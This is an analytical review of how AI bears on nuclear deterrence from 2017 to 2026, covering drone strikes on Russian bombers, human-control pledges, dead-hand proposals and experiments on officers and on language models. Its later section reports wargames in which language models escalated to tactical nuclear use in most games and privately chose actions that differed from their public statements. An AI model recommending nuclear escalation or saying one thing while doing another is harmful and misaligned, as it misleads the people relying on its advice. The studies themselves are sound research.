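On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled deep into the country, destroying bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. The attack confirmed Altmann and Sauer's 2017 warning that small, cheap drones could threaten a country's nuclear forces.

The drone attack on Russia's bombers was a poor test of whether AI can find hidden forces, because the bombers were in the open at known airfields, but it does bear on the last step of the chain. Geist and Lohn expected a defender to notice weapons stationed near its launchers, but Russia did not notice the drones in time. An attacker that could hide weapons near the roads that launchers use would be in the bottom row of the earlier table, where faster software makes the greatest difference. Winter-Levy argues from the same attack that a country facing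 a perfect missile defence might still retaliate by smuggling in nuclear weapons.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats Ukraine's strikes on targets linked to Russia's nuclear forces as one of several recent cases in which the risk of nuclear escalation did not prevent conventional attacks. But the case does not show that such attacks are safe between nuclear rivals. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow, and they could still retaliate against anyone else from submarines and silos.

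### The forecasts of 2017 to 2020

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors will watch the earth much more continuously (Lieber and Press, 2017) | Held | Satellite launches rose from about 100 a year in 2000–2010 to more than 2,800 in 2023. |
| Mobile missiles will become much easier to destroy (Lieber and Press, 2017) | Not shown for Russia or China, and untested for North Korea | MacDonald's models, coverage gaps and missile flight times |
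| Small drones will threaten nuclear forces (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) | Held for bombers on the ground | Ukraine's attack |
| An AI launcher hunter will need weapons close by (Geist and Lohn, 2018) | Held | The search area after a half-hour flight |
| Enemies will be able to deceive AI (the "Subversionists" in Geist and Lohn, 2018) | Held in research, untested in a nuclear crisis | The 13 broken defences |
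| Robots will find submarines at narrow points (Payne, 2018) | Untested in public | The arithmetic is favourable, but the sensors are unproven. |
| Robots will shadow missile submarines (Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) | No public sign of it | Limits on power and communication |
| States will invest more in hunting mobile missiles (Bracken, 2020) | Apparently holding for the United States | Pimpale reports that it will launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. |

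No forecast in the table has clearly failed, partly because several gave no date. Secrecy also makes the verdicts less certain, because intelligence agencies may be finding weapons, especially submarines, that outside experts believe are safe, as in the Cold War cases that Long and Green described. The search areas are more reliable than the verdicts on sensors because they depend on a truck's speed and a missile's flight time.

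## What nuclear-armed states did with AI, 2018 to 2026

There is no public evidence that any government has let AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general who had directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, found no sign that any nuclear-armed state even intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But he was almost certain that states would use AI in the systems around nuclear command, and most publicly known uses are of that kind.

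### AI at the Pentagon

Far more is public about the United States than about other nuclear-armed states. Scharre and Depp reported in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, which was concentrated on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from cyber attack.

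The armed forces are also exploring AI for missile warning (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and flag connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was a missile.

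Northrop's program is meant to produce fewer false tracks, which would make a mistaken launch less likely. But by Schelling's trade-off, a program that discards more false tracks may also discard more real ones unless it is better at telling them apart. Agahi also suggests using AI to spot faulty sensors and unreliable data. Such a program might have caught the failed chip that produced random missile counts in June 1980, but it would have had more trouble with the test tape of November 1979, which simulated an attack.

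Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, gives a more alarming account in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026). He writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing" to put AI tools into both their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. Part of the disagreement is about where nuclear command ends. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, according to Shanahan, and many conventional networks and sensors feed into them or could. A program that sorts satellite images for a conventional war might therefore influence a nuclear decision without being part of nuclear command.

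On that broader view, AI is already in use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among its uses. Still, the term "racing" is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon priorities that Scharre and Depp describe.

AI has had a clearer effect on the speed of conventional war. During the 2026 American and Israeli war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, and Agahi says this greatly shortened the targeting process. Agahi also cites the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The early articles had predicted that armed forces would adopt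 AI for speed, and the Pentagon did. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war could not test whether a nuclear-armed government losing that quickly would loosen its control over launches.

Nobody outside government can say whether AI will give a president more or less time to decide. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority, which is consistent with either outcome.

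### Russia's Poseidon

Apart from ordinary missiles, the main example of an uncrewed nuclear weapon is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo formerly called Status-6. President Vladimir Putin described it publicly in 2018, and SIPRI noted in June 2025 that it would reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz writes that it could in theory wait for years near an enemy coast. He adds that observers dispute whether it exists and, if so, how close it is to deployment.

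Depp and Scharre distinguish nuclear-armed drones from missiles, which also have no crews, because drones can return. A leader who launches a missile has decided to carry out a nuclear strike, but a leader may send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol before making that decision, as a warning or to move the weapon closer. Until someone decides, the weapon's safety depends on the drone's software and communications, both of which can fail. In 2017 a small US Army drone lost contact with its operators in southern Arizona and flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

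The danger from Russia's Poseidon torpedo depends on how Russia uses it. If Russia launches it only to retaliate, it acts like a very slow missile. On patrol it would be much harder to control, because seawater blocks radio and a commander might be unable to call it back. Depp and Scharre report that Russia apparently intends it as a second- or third-strike weapon, but they consider its future use unclear. Poseidon is weak evidence about AI, since a torpedo can follow a programmed route without machine learning.

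The new American B-21 bomber will be able to fly some missions without a crew. Senior officers have said it will have a crew on nuclear missions, but Depp and Scharre pointed out in 2024 that this was not official policy. They urged the Pentagon to rule out putting nuclear weapons on any recoverable drone.

### What governments have promised

Governments have made several statements about human control of nuclear weapons since 2022. Depp and Scharre quote the American and British policies, and Shanahan quotes a joint paper by France, Britain and the United States. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes the statement that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in November 2024.

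| Date | Source | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| 2022 | British defence AI strategy | Human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times | How far nuclear systems may use AI |
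| July 2022 | Working paper by France, Britain and the United States | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | AI, which it does not mention |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, analysis and advice |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI | How states should put this into practice |

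The 2022 American policy covers more than the 2024 statement with China, because it requires human involvement in the actions that inform the president as well as in the decision itself. Under the 2024 wording, a government could let AI select the evidence, assess the threat and draft the options, provided that a person made the final choice.

According to Shanahan, a draft of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI included a broader commitment for governments to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The final version, which sixty countries have endorsed, does not mention nuclear weapons.

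Horowitz lists four nuclear-armed states that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions: Britain, China, France and the United States. SIPRI counts "just over half" of the nine nuclear-armed states as committed to human control, which implies five, probably because it also counts a document from a 2024 summit on military AI.

According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), the UN resolution was the General Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that AI systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. In the committee vote in November 2025, 115 states supported it, 8 opposed it, including Russia and the United States, and 44 abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state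 either opposed the resolution or abstained.

The vote does not show that these governments plan to automate launches. The United States opposed a text that largely resembled its own 2022 policy. It also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, saying that it risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology", though it had supported a similar resolution in 2024. It probably had the same objection to the nuclear resolution. But without international rules, each government can abandon its pledge whenever it wants.

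Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press for such rules. On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, the Associated Press reported in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

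### What "human control" leaves open

A person can make the final decision and still depend on software for everything they know about the situation. Depp and Scharre ask whether an officer may relay a program's recommendation to attack, or must first study the data and reach an independent judgement. Wording matters too, as it did on Petrov's screen. A program that has learned to recognise a missile being fuelled could report "fueling" or the more alarming "preparing to launch".

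The United States already requires two independent kinds of sensor to confirm a missile attack. Depp and Scharre ask whether it should also require two AI systems that use different algorithms and different training data. A second system would help less against deliberate deception than against ordinary errors, because one altered image can often fool both systems.

Shanahan worries that leaders may not know AI was involved. An analyst might use a language model for an ordinary intelligence assessment, which other analysts then use in a report that reaches nuclear planners. If one in ten assessments relied on such a tool, a briefing that drew on 20 independent assessments would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one that did. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, so that a president would at least know where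 to ask questions.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends "fail-safe reviews", in which independent experts periodically examine nuclear systems for ways that an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act could lead to a launch. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. The organisation doubts that either assumption holds for AI. Fail-safe reviews would be more useful than another general promise of human control, because they would show where AI is in use. But they would reassure a rival only if the government shared some of the results with it.

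Some strategists want more AI in nuclear planning. Peters (2026) argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that American commanders should use AI to predict how an enemy would respond to an attack, while people still make the decision. He imagines a program that assesses a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base and estimates a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks in return, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii.

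Such figures would be very hard to check. If the chance of a nuclear response were 12 per cent, there would still be about a 28 per cent chance that ten similar strikes provoked none, and no president could order even one strike as an experiment. SIPRI adds that AI is much better at predicting events that follow physical laws, such as where a missile will land, than at working out what a government intends. Nobody has shown that models can predict enemy behaviour better than people can, though Peters reasonably says it would be irresponsible not to use ones that did. Human advisers' guesses are also hard to check, but advisers are less likely to present them as exact percentages.

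### Nuclear risk from conventional AI

AI in conventional forces could increase nuclear danger even if a government kept all AI out of its nuclear forces. SIPRI argues that it could rush decisions, distort leaders' view of a crisis or make nuclear forces seem easier to destroy. Conventional and nuclear weapons also share equipment, such as Russia's Iskander system, which can fire missiles with either kind of warhead.

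The risk also depends on how quickly a state can launch. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to fire within minutes of a warning. China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. France has no launch-on-warning policy. China, India and France would therefore have more time to correct an error in AI analysis than Russia or the United States. The American, French and Russian leaders can each order a launch alone, but SIPRI suggests requiring several people to approve it at different points.

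Russia's nuclear doctrine provides some evidence for SIPRI's argument. The version issued in November 2024 added drones to the air attacks that might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI connects the change to Russian concern about drone attacks in the war with Ukraine. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Drones thus affected nuclear policy without any change in nuclear command. But Russia has not acted on the new wording, and its concern would make sense even if the drones had used no AI.

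According to Arms Control Today, India attacked infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. Unlike Ukraine, which attacked Russian bombers, India is itself nuclear-armed, but a single case cannot show how often such restraint would hold.

SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term, but thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

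### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz's 2026 essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* tries to explain why AI might make nuclear forces more dangerous at one time and safer at another. It compares how well a technology works with how well people think it works, and divides the relationship between the two into three stages.

In the first stage, people expect too much of AI. Armed forces may trust a warning program that lacks good training data, or take risks in a crisis because they believe AI has found the enemy's weapons. Horowitz thinks this stage is the most dangerous. In the second stage, early failures have made people trust the technology less than it deserves. Officers who distrust a good program might ignore evidence that a warning is false. Horowitz compares this stage with the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred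 familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better weapons that were already available. In the third stage, which he calls calibration, experience has brought expectations into line with performance.

The earlier example of a warning system shows why the first two stages matter. In a crisis with a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of attack, an alarm was about 91 per cent likely to be real if the system gave one false alarm in 10,000 days. If officers believe that rate but the system really gives one false alarm in 1,000 days, they will think an alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real when the true figure is 50 per cent. If instead engineers have cut false alarms from one in 1,000 days to one in 10,000 but officers still assume the old rate, they will treat the next alarm as 50 per cent likely to be real when the true figure is 91 per cent.

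Horowitz recommends training and education to make expectations more realistic. He also thinks a little distrust might be useful in missile warning because it would protect against automation bias. The stages do not have to follow in order, since an accident can turn a whole organisation against a technology.

Nuclear forces may find the third stage unusually hard to reach. People learn how far to trust navigation software because they see every day whether it is right. Warning officers see few serious alarms and, so far, no real attacks. If their command also replaces the software every year or two, they may have to start learning again before they understand the previous version. Horowitz's theory therefore gives a clear reason to expect early mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect that officers will correct them over time.

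### Do insecure states automate more?

Horowitz also repeats the prediction he made with two co-authors in 2019 that governments confident in their second-strike capability will avoid risky automation. What nuclear-armed states have done in the seven years since is a rough test of that prediction.

| State | Security of its forces | Public conduct | Fit with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Submarines that rivals are unlikely to find | Promises human control and explores AI for warning | Good |
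| Russia | Large arsenal, but weaker conventional forces than the United States | Keeps Perimeter and is developing Poseidon | Good only if conventional weakness counts |
| China | Growing arsenal, with probable concern about American conventional weapons | Expands its forces and promised human control in 2024 | Poor so far |
| Britain and France | Small arsenals that rely heavily on submarines | Promise human control | Good if they trust the submarines |
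| North Korea and Pakistan | Small and more vulnerable arsenals | No public evidence of AI in nuclear command | Untested |

Russia is the best-known example of risky automation, but its arsenal is far from the most vulnerable. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons to its conventional weakness, which might lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it adds a second reason for automating besides fear of losing the ability to strike back, and the theory becomes hard to refute if either reason counts as support for it.

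Russia's type of government offers a third explanation. Like Johnson, Horowitz thinks autocrats may be drawn to automation because they distrust their own soldiers, although he admits they may also dislike handing power to machines. China should have two reasons to automate, since it is an autocracy and appears to doubt the security of its arsenal. Yet it has publicly accepted human control, and there is no public sign that it has automated launch decisions. This may be because it can afford more missiles. Horowitz suggests in a footnote that larger arsenals or better launchers may reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI, and China's build-up fits that idea better than it fits the main prediction.

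The theory is discouraging for arms control. Horowitz expects insecure states to be less willing to promise human control, because they gain the most from automatic retaliation. Agreements would then mainly attract governments that were not planning to automate anyway, so the British, French and American pledges may have changed little. China's pledge is worded more narrowly but is more valuable if its leaders were tempted to automate retaliation.

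Horowitz also proposes an agreement on accidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the Cold War agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. Governments would share information about these weapons in peacetime, so that a rival might believe them if they said a clash was an accident. This would suit insecure states better than a ban on automatic retaliation, because they would not have to give up any protection for their nuclear forces.

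### An American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy to American officers, thought the United States was becoming less secure and might need to automate its nuclear response. In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019), they argued that new weapons were leaving less time to respond to an attack. They quoted a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might also destroy parts of the American command system before anyone detected them.

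Under their proposal, the president would approve responses to various attacks in advance. AI would detect an attack, choose the matching response and send the order. They said this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the attack.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives and saw serious drawbacks in all of them. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place missiles close to Russia and China, so that both countries faced equally short warnings and had a reason to negotiate.

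The article was more cautious than its title. It called AI "no panacea", and its main concern was the shrinking time available, whatever solution the country chose. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, later described the response as mostly critical and said the title was meant to draw readers in. One reply in War on the Rocks called an autonomous nuclear command system "a recipe for disaster".

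The United States did not adopt the idea. Depp and Scharre conclude that the 2022 policy appears to forbid such a system, though they want the Pentagon to say so explicitly. In April 2023 members of Congress from both parties proposed a law to ban funding for any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Depp and Scharre favour a law because a later administration could not drop it without Congress.

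Lowther and McGiffin were right that some new weapons shorten warning time, but a president who can rely on the submarines does not have to launch quickly. The harder problem is getting an order to them if the attack has destroyed the command system. Sturdier communications would help and still leave the decision to a person. An automatic system would depend on the same communications, so its speed would help only if it sent the order before they failed, which would mean acting on a warning that nobody had checked.

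## From scenarios to experiments, 2023 to 2026

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no two nuclear powers have fought each other in a war shaped by AI. Writers on the subject therefore spent years reasoning from deterrence theory, Cold War cases and hypothetical crises. From 2023, some began to collect data by surveying politicians, testing army cadets and having language models play national leaders.

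### Fiction as a method

The older method continued alongside the new ones. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) used short stories about a war over Taiwan to examine a theory from the 1960s by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Snyder argued that when neither of two nuclear rivals can win an all-out nuclear war, both may feel freer to fight smaller wars.

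Scholars disagree about how safe those small wars are. Some think they stay small because both sides fear escalation. Others think every small war carries some risk of getting out of control, and that governments exploit that risk to win concessions. Johnson prefers the second view and supports it by adapting an argument from Robert Jervis. Jervis argued that better brakes would not make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before. Johnson likewise expects governments with better AI in their warning and command systems to take bigger risks.

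In his first story, set in 2030, China and the United States have both rushed AI advisers into service before they were fully tested. At 06:30, a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel and sinks it. Within twenty minutes, automated propaganda, faked videos and false-flag operations have pushed events past Beijing's threshold for action. The crisis ends in a nuclear exchange authorised by leaders on both sides, and investigators later find it reassuring that neither side used fully autonomous weapons.

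Johnson acknowledges that the hypotheses in such stories are often impossible to refute, that their writers tend to repeat what their own security community already believes, and that new technology can work in them like magic. He therefore proposes standards for scenarios. One is that a scenario should test a falsifiable hypothesis that goes beyond "all other things being equal", although his own hypothesis, that AI makes an unintended nuclear detonation more likely, includes almost exactly that phrase.

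He also writes that the stories support the second reading of Snyder's theory, but they can't, because he decided how they would end. A story can make its author's assumptions easy to see and show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but not how real people would behave at any step. Experiments can provide a little evidence about that.

### A threat that nobody can call off

Earlier writers mostly expected governments to automate nuclear launch out of fear that an enemy would destroy their leaders or weapons first. In *Delegating Destruction*, a research note in *International Organization*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested a more aggressive motive: a government might automate its weapons to make its threats more believable.

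Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would be close to suicide, so the other side may assume the threat is a bluff. Fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching. Suppose a government would abandon an ally only if it saw more than a 30 per cent risk of a nuclear strike. It stands firm if it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy leader would carry out a threat. But if a machine controls the launch and the government puts the chance at 35 per cent, it abandons the ally and the aggressor wins without firing anything.

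Schwartz and Horowitz preregistered their experiments, filing their hypotheses before they collected the data. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

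Members of the public each read one version. Members of Parliament each read both, in random order, because only 117 took part. The first public survey included a sentence saying that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. The second public survey and the survey of MPs left that sentence out, because some automatic systems might allow a human to override them.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
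|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39 per cent for both) |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat that Putin controlled. But automation did not make people give in as a group, as between 42 and 47 per cent still supported defying the threat, depending on the version.

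The MPs' answers support the prediction but not the reasoning behind it. The MPs were less willing to defy the machine than to defy Putin, but they did not think it more likely to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that the machine's novelty would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey tested neither. The effect amounts to ten or eleven MPs out of 117.

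The first public survey has a similar problem. Automation should deter NATO only if it increases the added danger of defying Russia rather than holding back. It raised the perceived chance of a launch by about 12 points if NATO attacked, and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by about 13 points if NATO held back. If people treated both answers as probabilities, the added danger of attacking did not grow. Fear of an accident gives NATO a reason to back down only if Russia would then switch off the automated system.

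*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a third group, which helps to separate the effect of automation from the effect of an explicit threat. This group read a vague threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. Both explicit threats worked better than the vague one. The automated threat also made the public feel more threatened, more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons than the vague threat did, but on these measures it did not differ significantly from the explicit threat that Putin controlled. Most of the political backlash therefore seems to come from threatening nuclear war explicitly, and automating such a threat would add little to it.

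The experiment also assumes away a problem that Horowitz and two co-authors had raised in 2019, which is how to prove to an opponent that a computer really controls the launch. In the story, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the machine was on, unlike with the secret Perimeter system. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a doubtful claim might frighten an opponent, but they leave that for later research. Their data so far show only how people say they would react once they believe that a computer controls the launch.

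### Do officers defer to machines?

The claim that officers will trust a machine too readily had rested on research with civilians and on accidents, such as Patriot crews shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared future officers with civilians directly. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared the results with those of 702 people from a 2022 survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

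Each person saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually gave advice, and the person could change their answer. Some people read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others read that it was still in testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

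On the easier pictures, where a careful person could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

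Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. In terms of Horowitz's three stages, the cadets look closer to calibration than to overconfidence.

Kahn and colleagues think training is the most likely explanation, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill may also play a part. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. Civilians identified only 52 per cent, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation. Timing may matter too, because the civilians took the test three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used a language model.

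The study is less informative about the opposite error, rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues give an example from 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their computer's correct identification of it as civilian. They report that both groups in the experiment rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. The cadets should have seen about 524 easy pictures with AI advice, and the comparison covers 516, so it seems to include cases where the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

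The result weakens the general claim that officers defer to machines, since these cadets did so less than civilians and were wary of untested advice. It is less informative about nuclear warning. A cadet who sees ten aircraft in a few minutes, each with visible clues, is in a very different position from an officer who sees one alarm after years of silence and cannot look at the missile. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Following wrong advice one time in twelve would be far too often in a missile warning centre, even if civilians would do worse.

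### Language models as national leaders

Kenneth Payne, who had written in *Survival* in 2018 about how AI might change strategy, later tested AI systems. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then publicly stated what it would do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the statement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war and were presented to the models as descriptions without numbers. Sometimes the program imitated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

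At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war.

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached a threat of all-out nuclear attack | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
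|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, through accidents |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. It crossed the threshold every time when there was a deadline, and won 75 per cent of those games. The storylines also differed, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of time pressure. Still, testing only without a deadline would have made the model look very restrained.

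After a nuclear signal or strike, the opponent reduced its aggression only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

Some of this aggression came from the design. The games had winners, the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again. Accidents also increased the violence in 86 per cent of the games. A human player who wanted to win might well have used nuclear weapons too, since nobody would really have died.

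Payne also reports that the models' behaviour supports Schelling's ideas about commitment and Herman Kahn's picture of escalation as a ladder. That support is weak, because the models learned from human writing that includes a great deal of Cold War strategy, and they may reason like Schelling only because they learned from him. Payne himself suggests that training on such writing may be why they treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

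### One decision at a time

Similar tests preceded Payne's. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). That game offered no nuclear options. Also in 2024, Rivera and colleagues let models use nuclear weapons against invented countries, and in rare cases the models did.

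Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of having them play a long game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers used real countries and asked eight models what the country in each scenario should do. In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a different random order each time, producing about 380,000 answers in all.

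Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The gap between Payne's 95 per cent and the benchmark's 2 per cent is smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts games and the second counts single answers. Payne's games averaged 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If every decision carried an independent 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 95 per cent of games would include at least one use. At 2 per cent per decision, almost half would. This comparison is rough, because decisions in a real game affect one another, but it shows how an adviser that rarely recommends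 a nuclear strike could become dangerous in a long crisis.

The answers were also unstable. When given the same escalation prompt five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officers who asked the same question could get very different advice. The advice also varied by country. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in states' nuclear policies rather than bias.

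Small changes in wording affected some models. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 points, but made no significant difference to five of the eight models. The benchmark used only English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines the effect of language, and Jensen and colleagues report its finding that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

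It is hard to say whether newer models behave differently. Only GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the benchmark. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its benchmark answers, so the design of a test can matter more than the age of the model. It is therefore not evidence of progress that Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games while Sonnet 4.5 never recommended them in the benchmark. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, but there seems to be no published test of them in nuclear crises. Comparing old and new models would require giving them the same questions, such as those Jensen and colleagues have published.

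The benchmark has no human results for comparison either. Many of its situations come from strategic studies research, so it tests how models respond to crises that scholars already worry about.

### Singer's objection

Payne's results became famous, and the *New York Post* called the models "bloodthirsty". Peter W. Singer, who writes about the future of war, thought the attention was misplaced. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argued that a model's choices in a game reveal little about how a war would begin, because no government is likely to let a model make such choices. Singer had earlier helped coin the term "fictional intelligence" for the kind of realistic story that Johnson writes, so he was not objecting to imagined scenarios in general.

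Singer's reasons include the familiar problems of deception and missing training data, and the fact that American law now calls for a human in the loop. His main reason is that politicians do not give away the most important decision of their lives, and autocrats are even less willing to. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He thinks AI is more likely to contribute to nuclear war through arms races, miscalculation and weapons that leave less time to decide. The journal articles of 2017 to 2019 described largely the same dangers.

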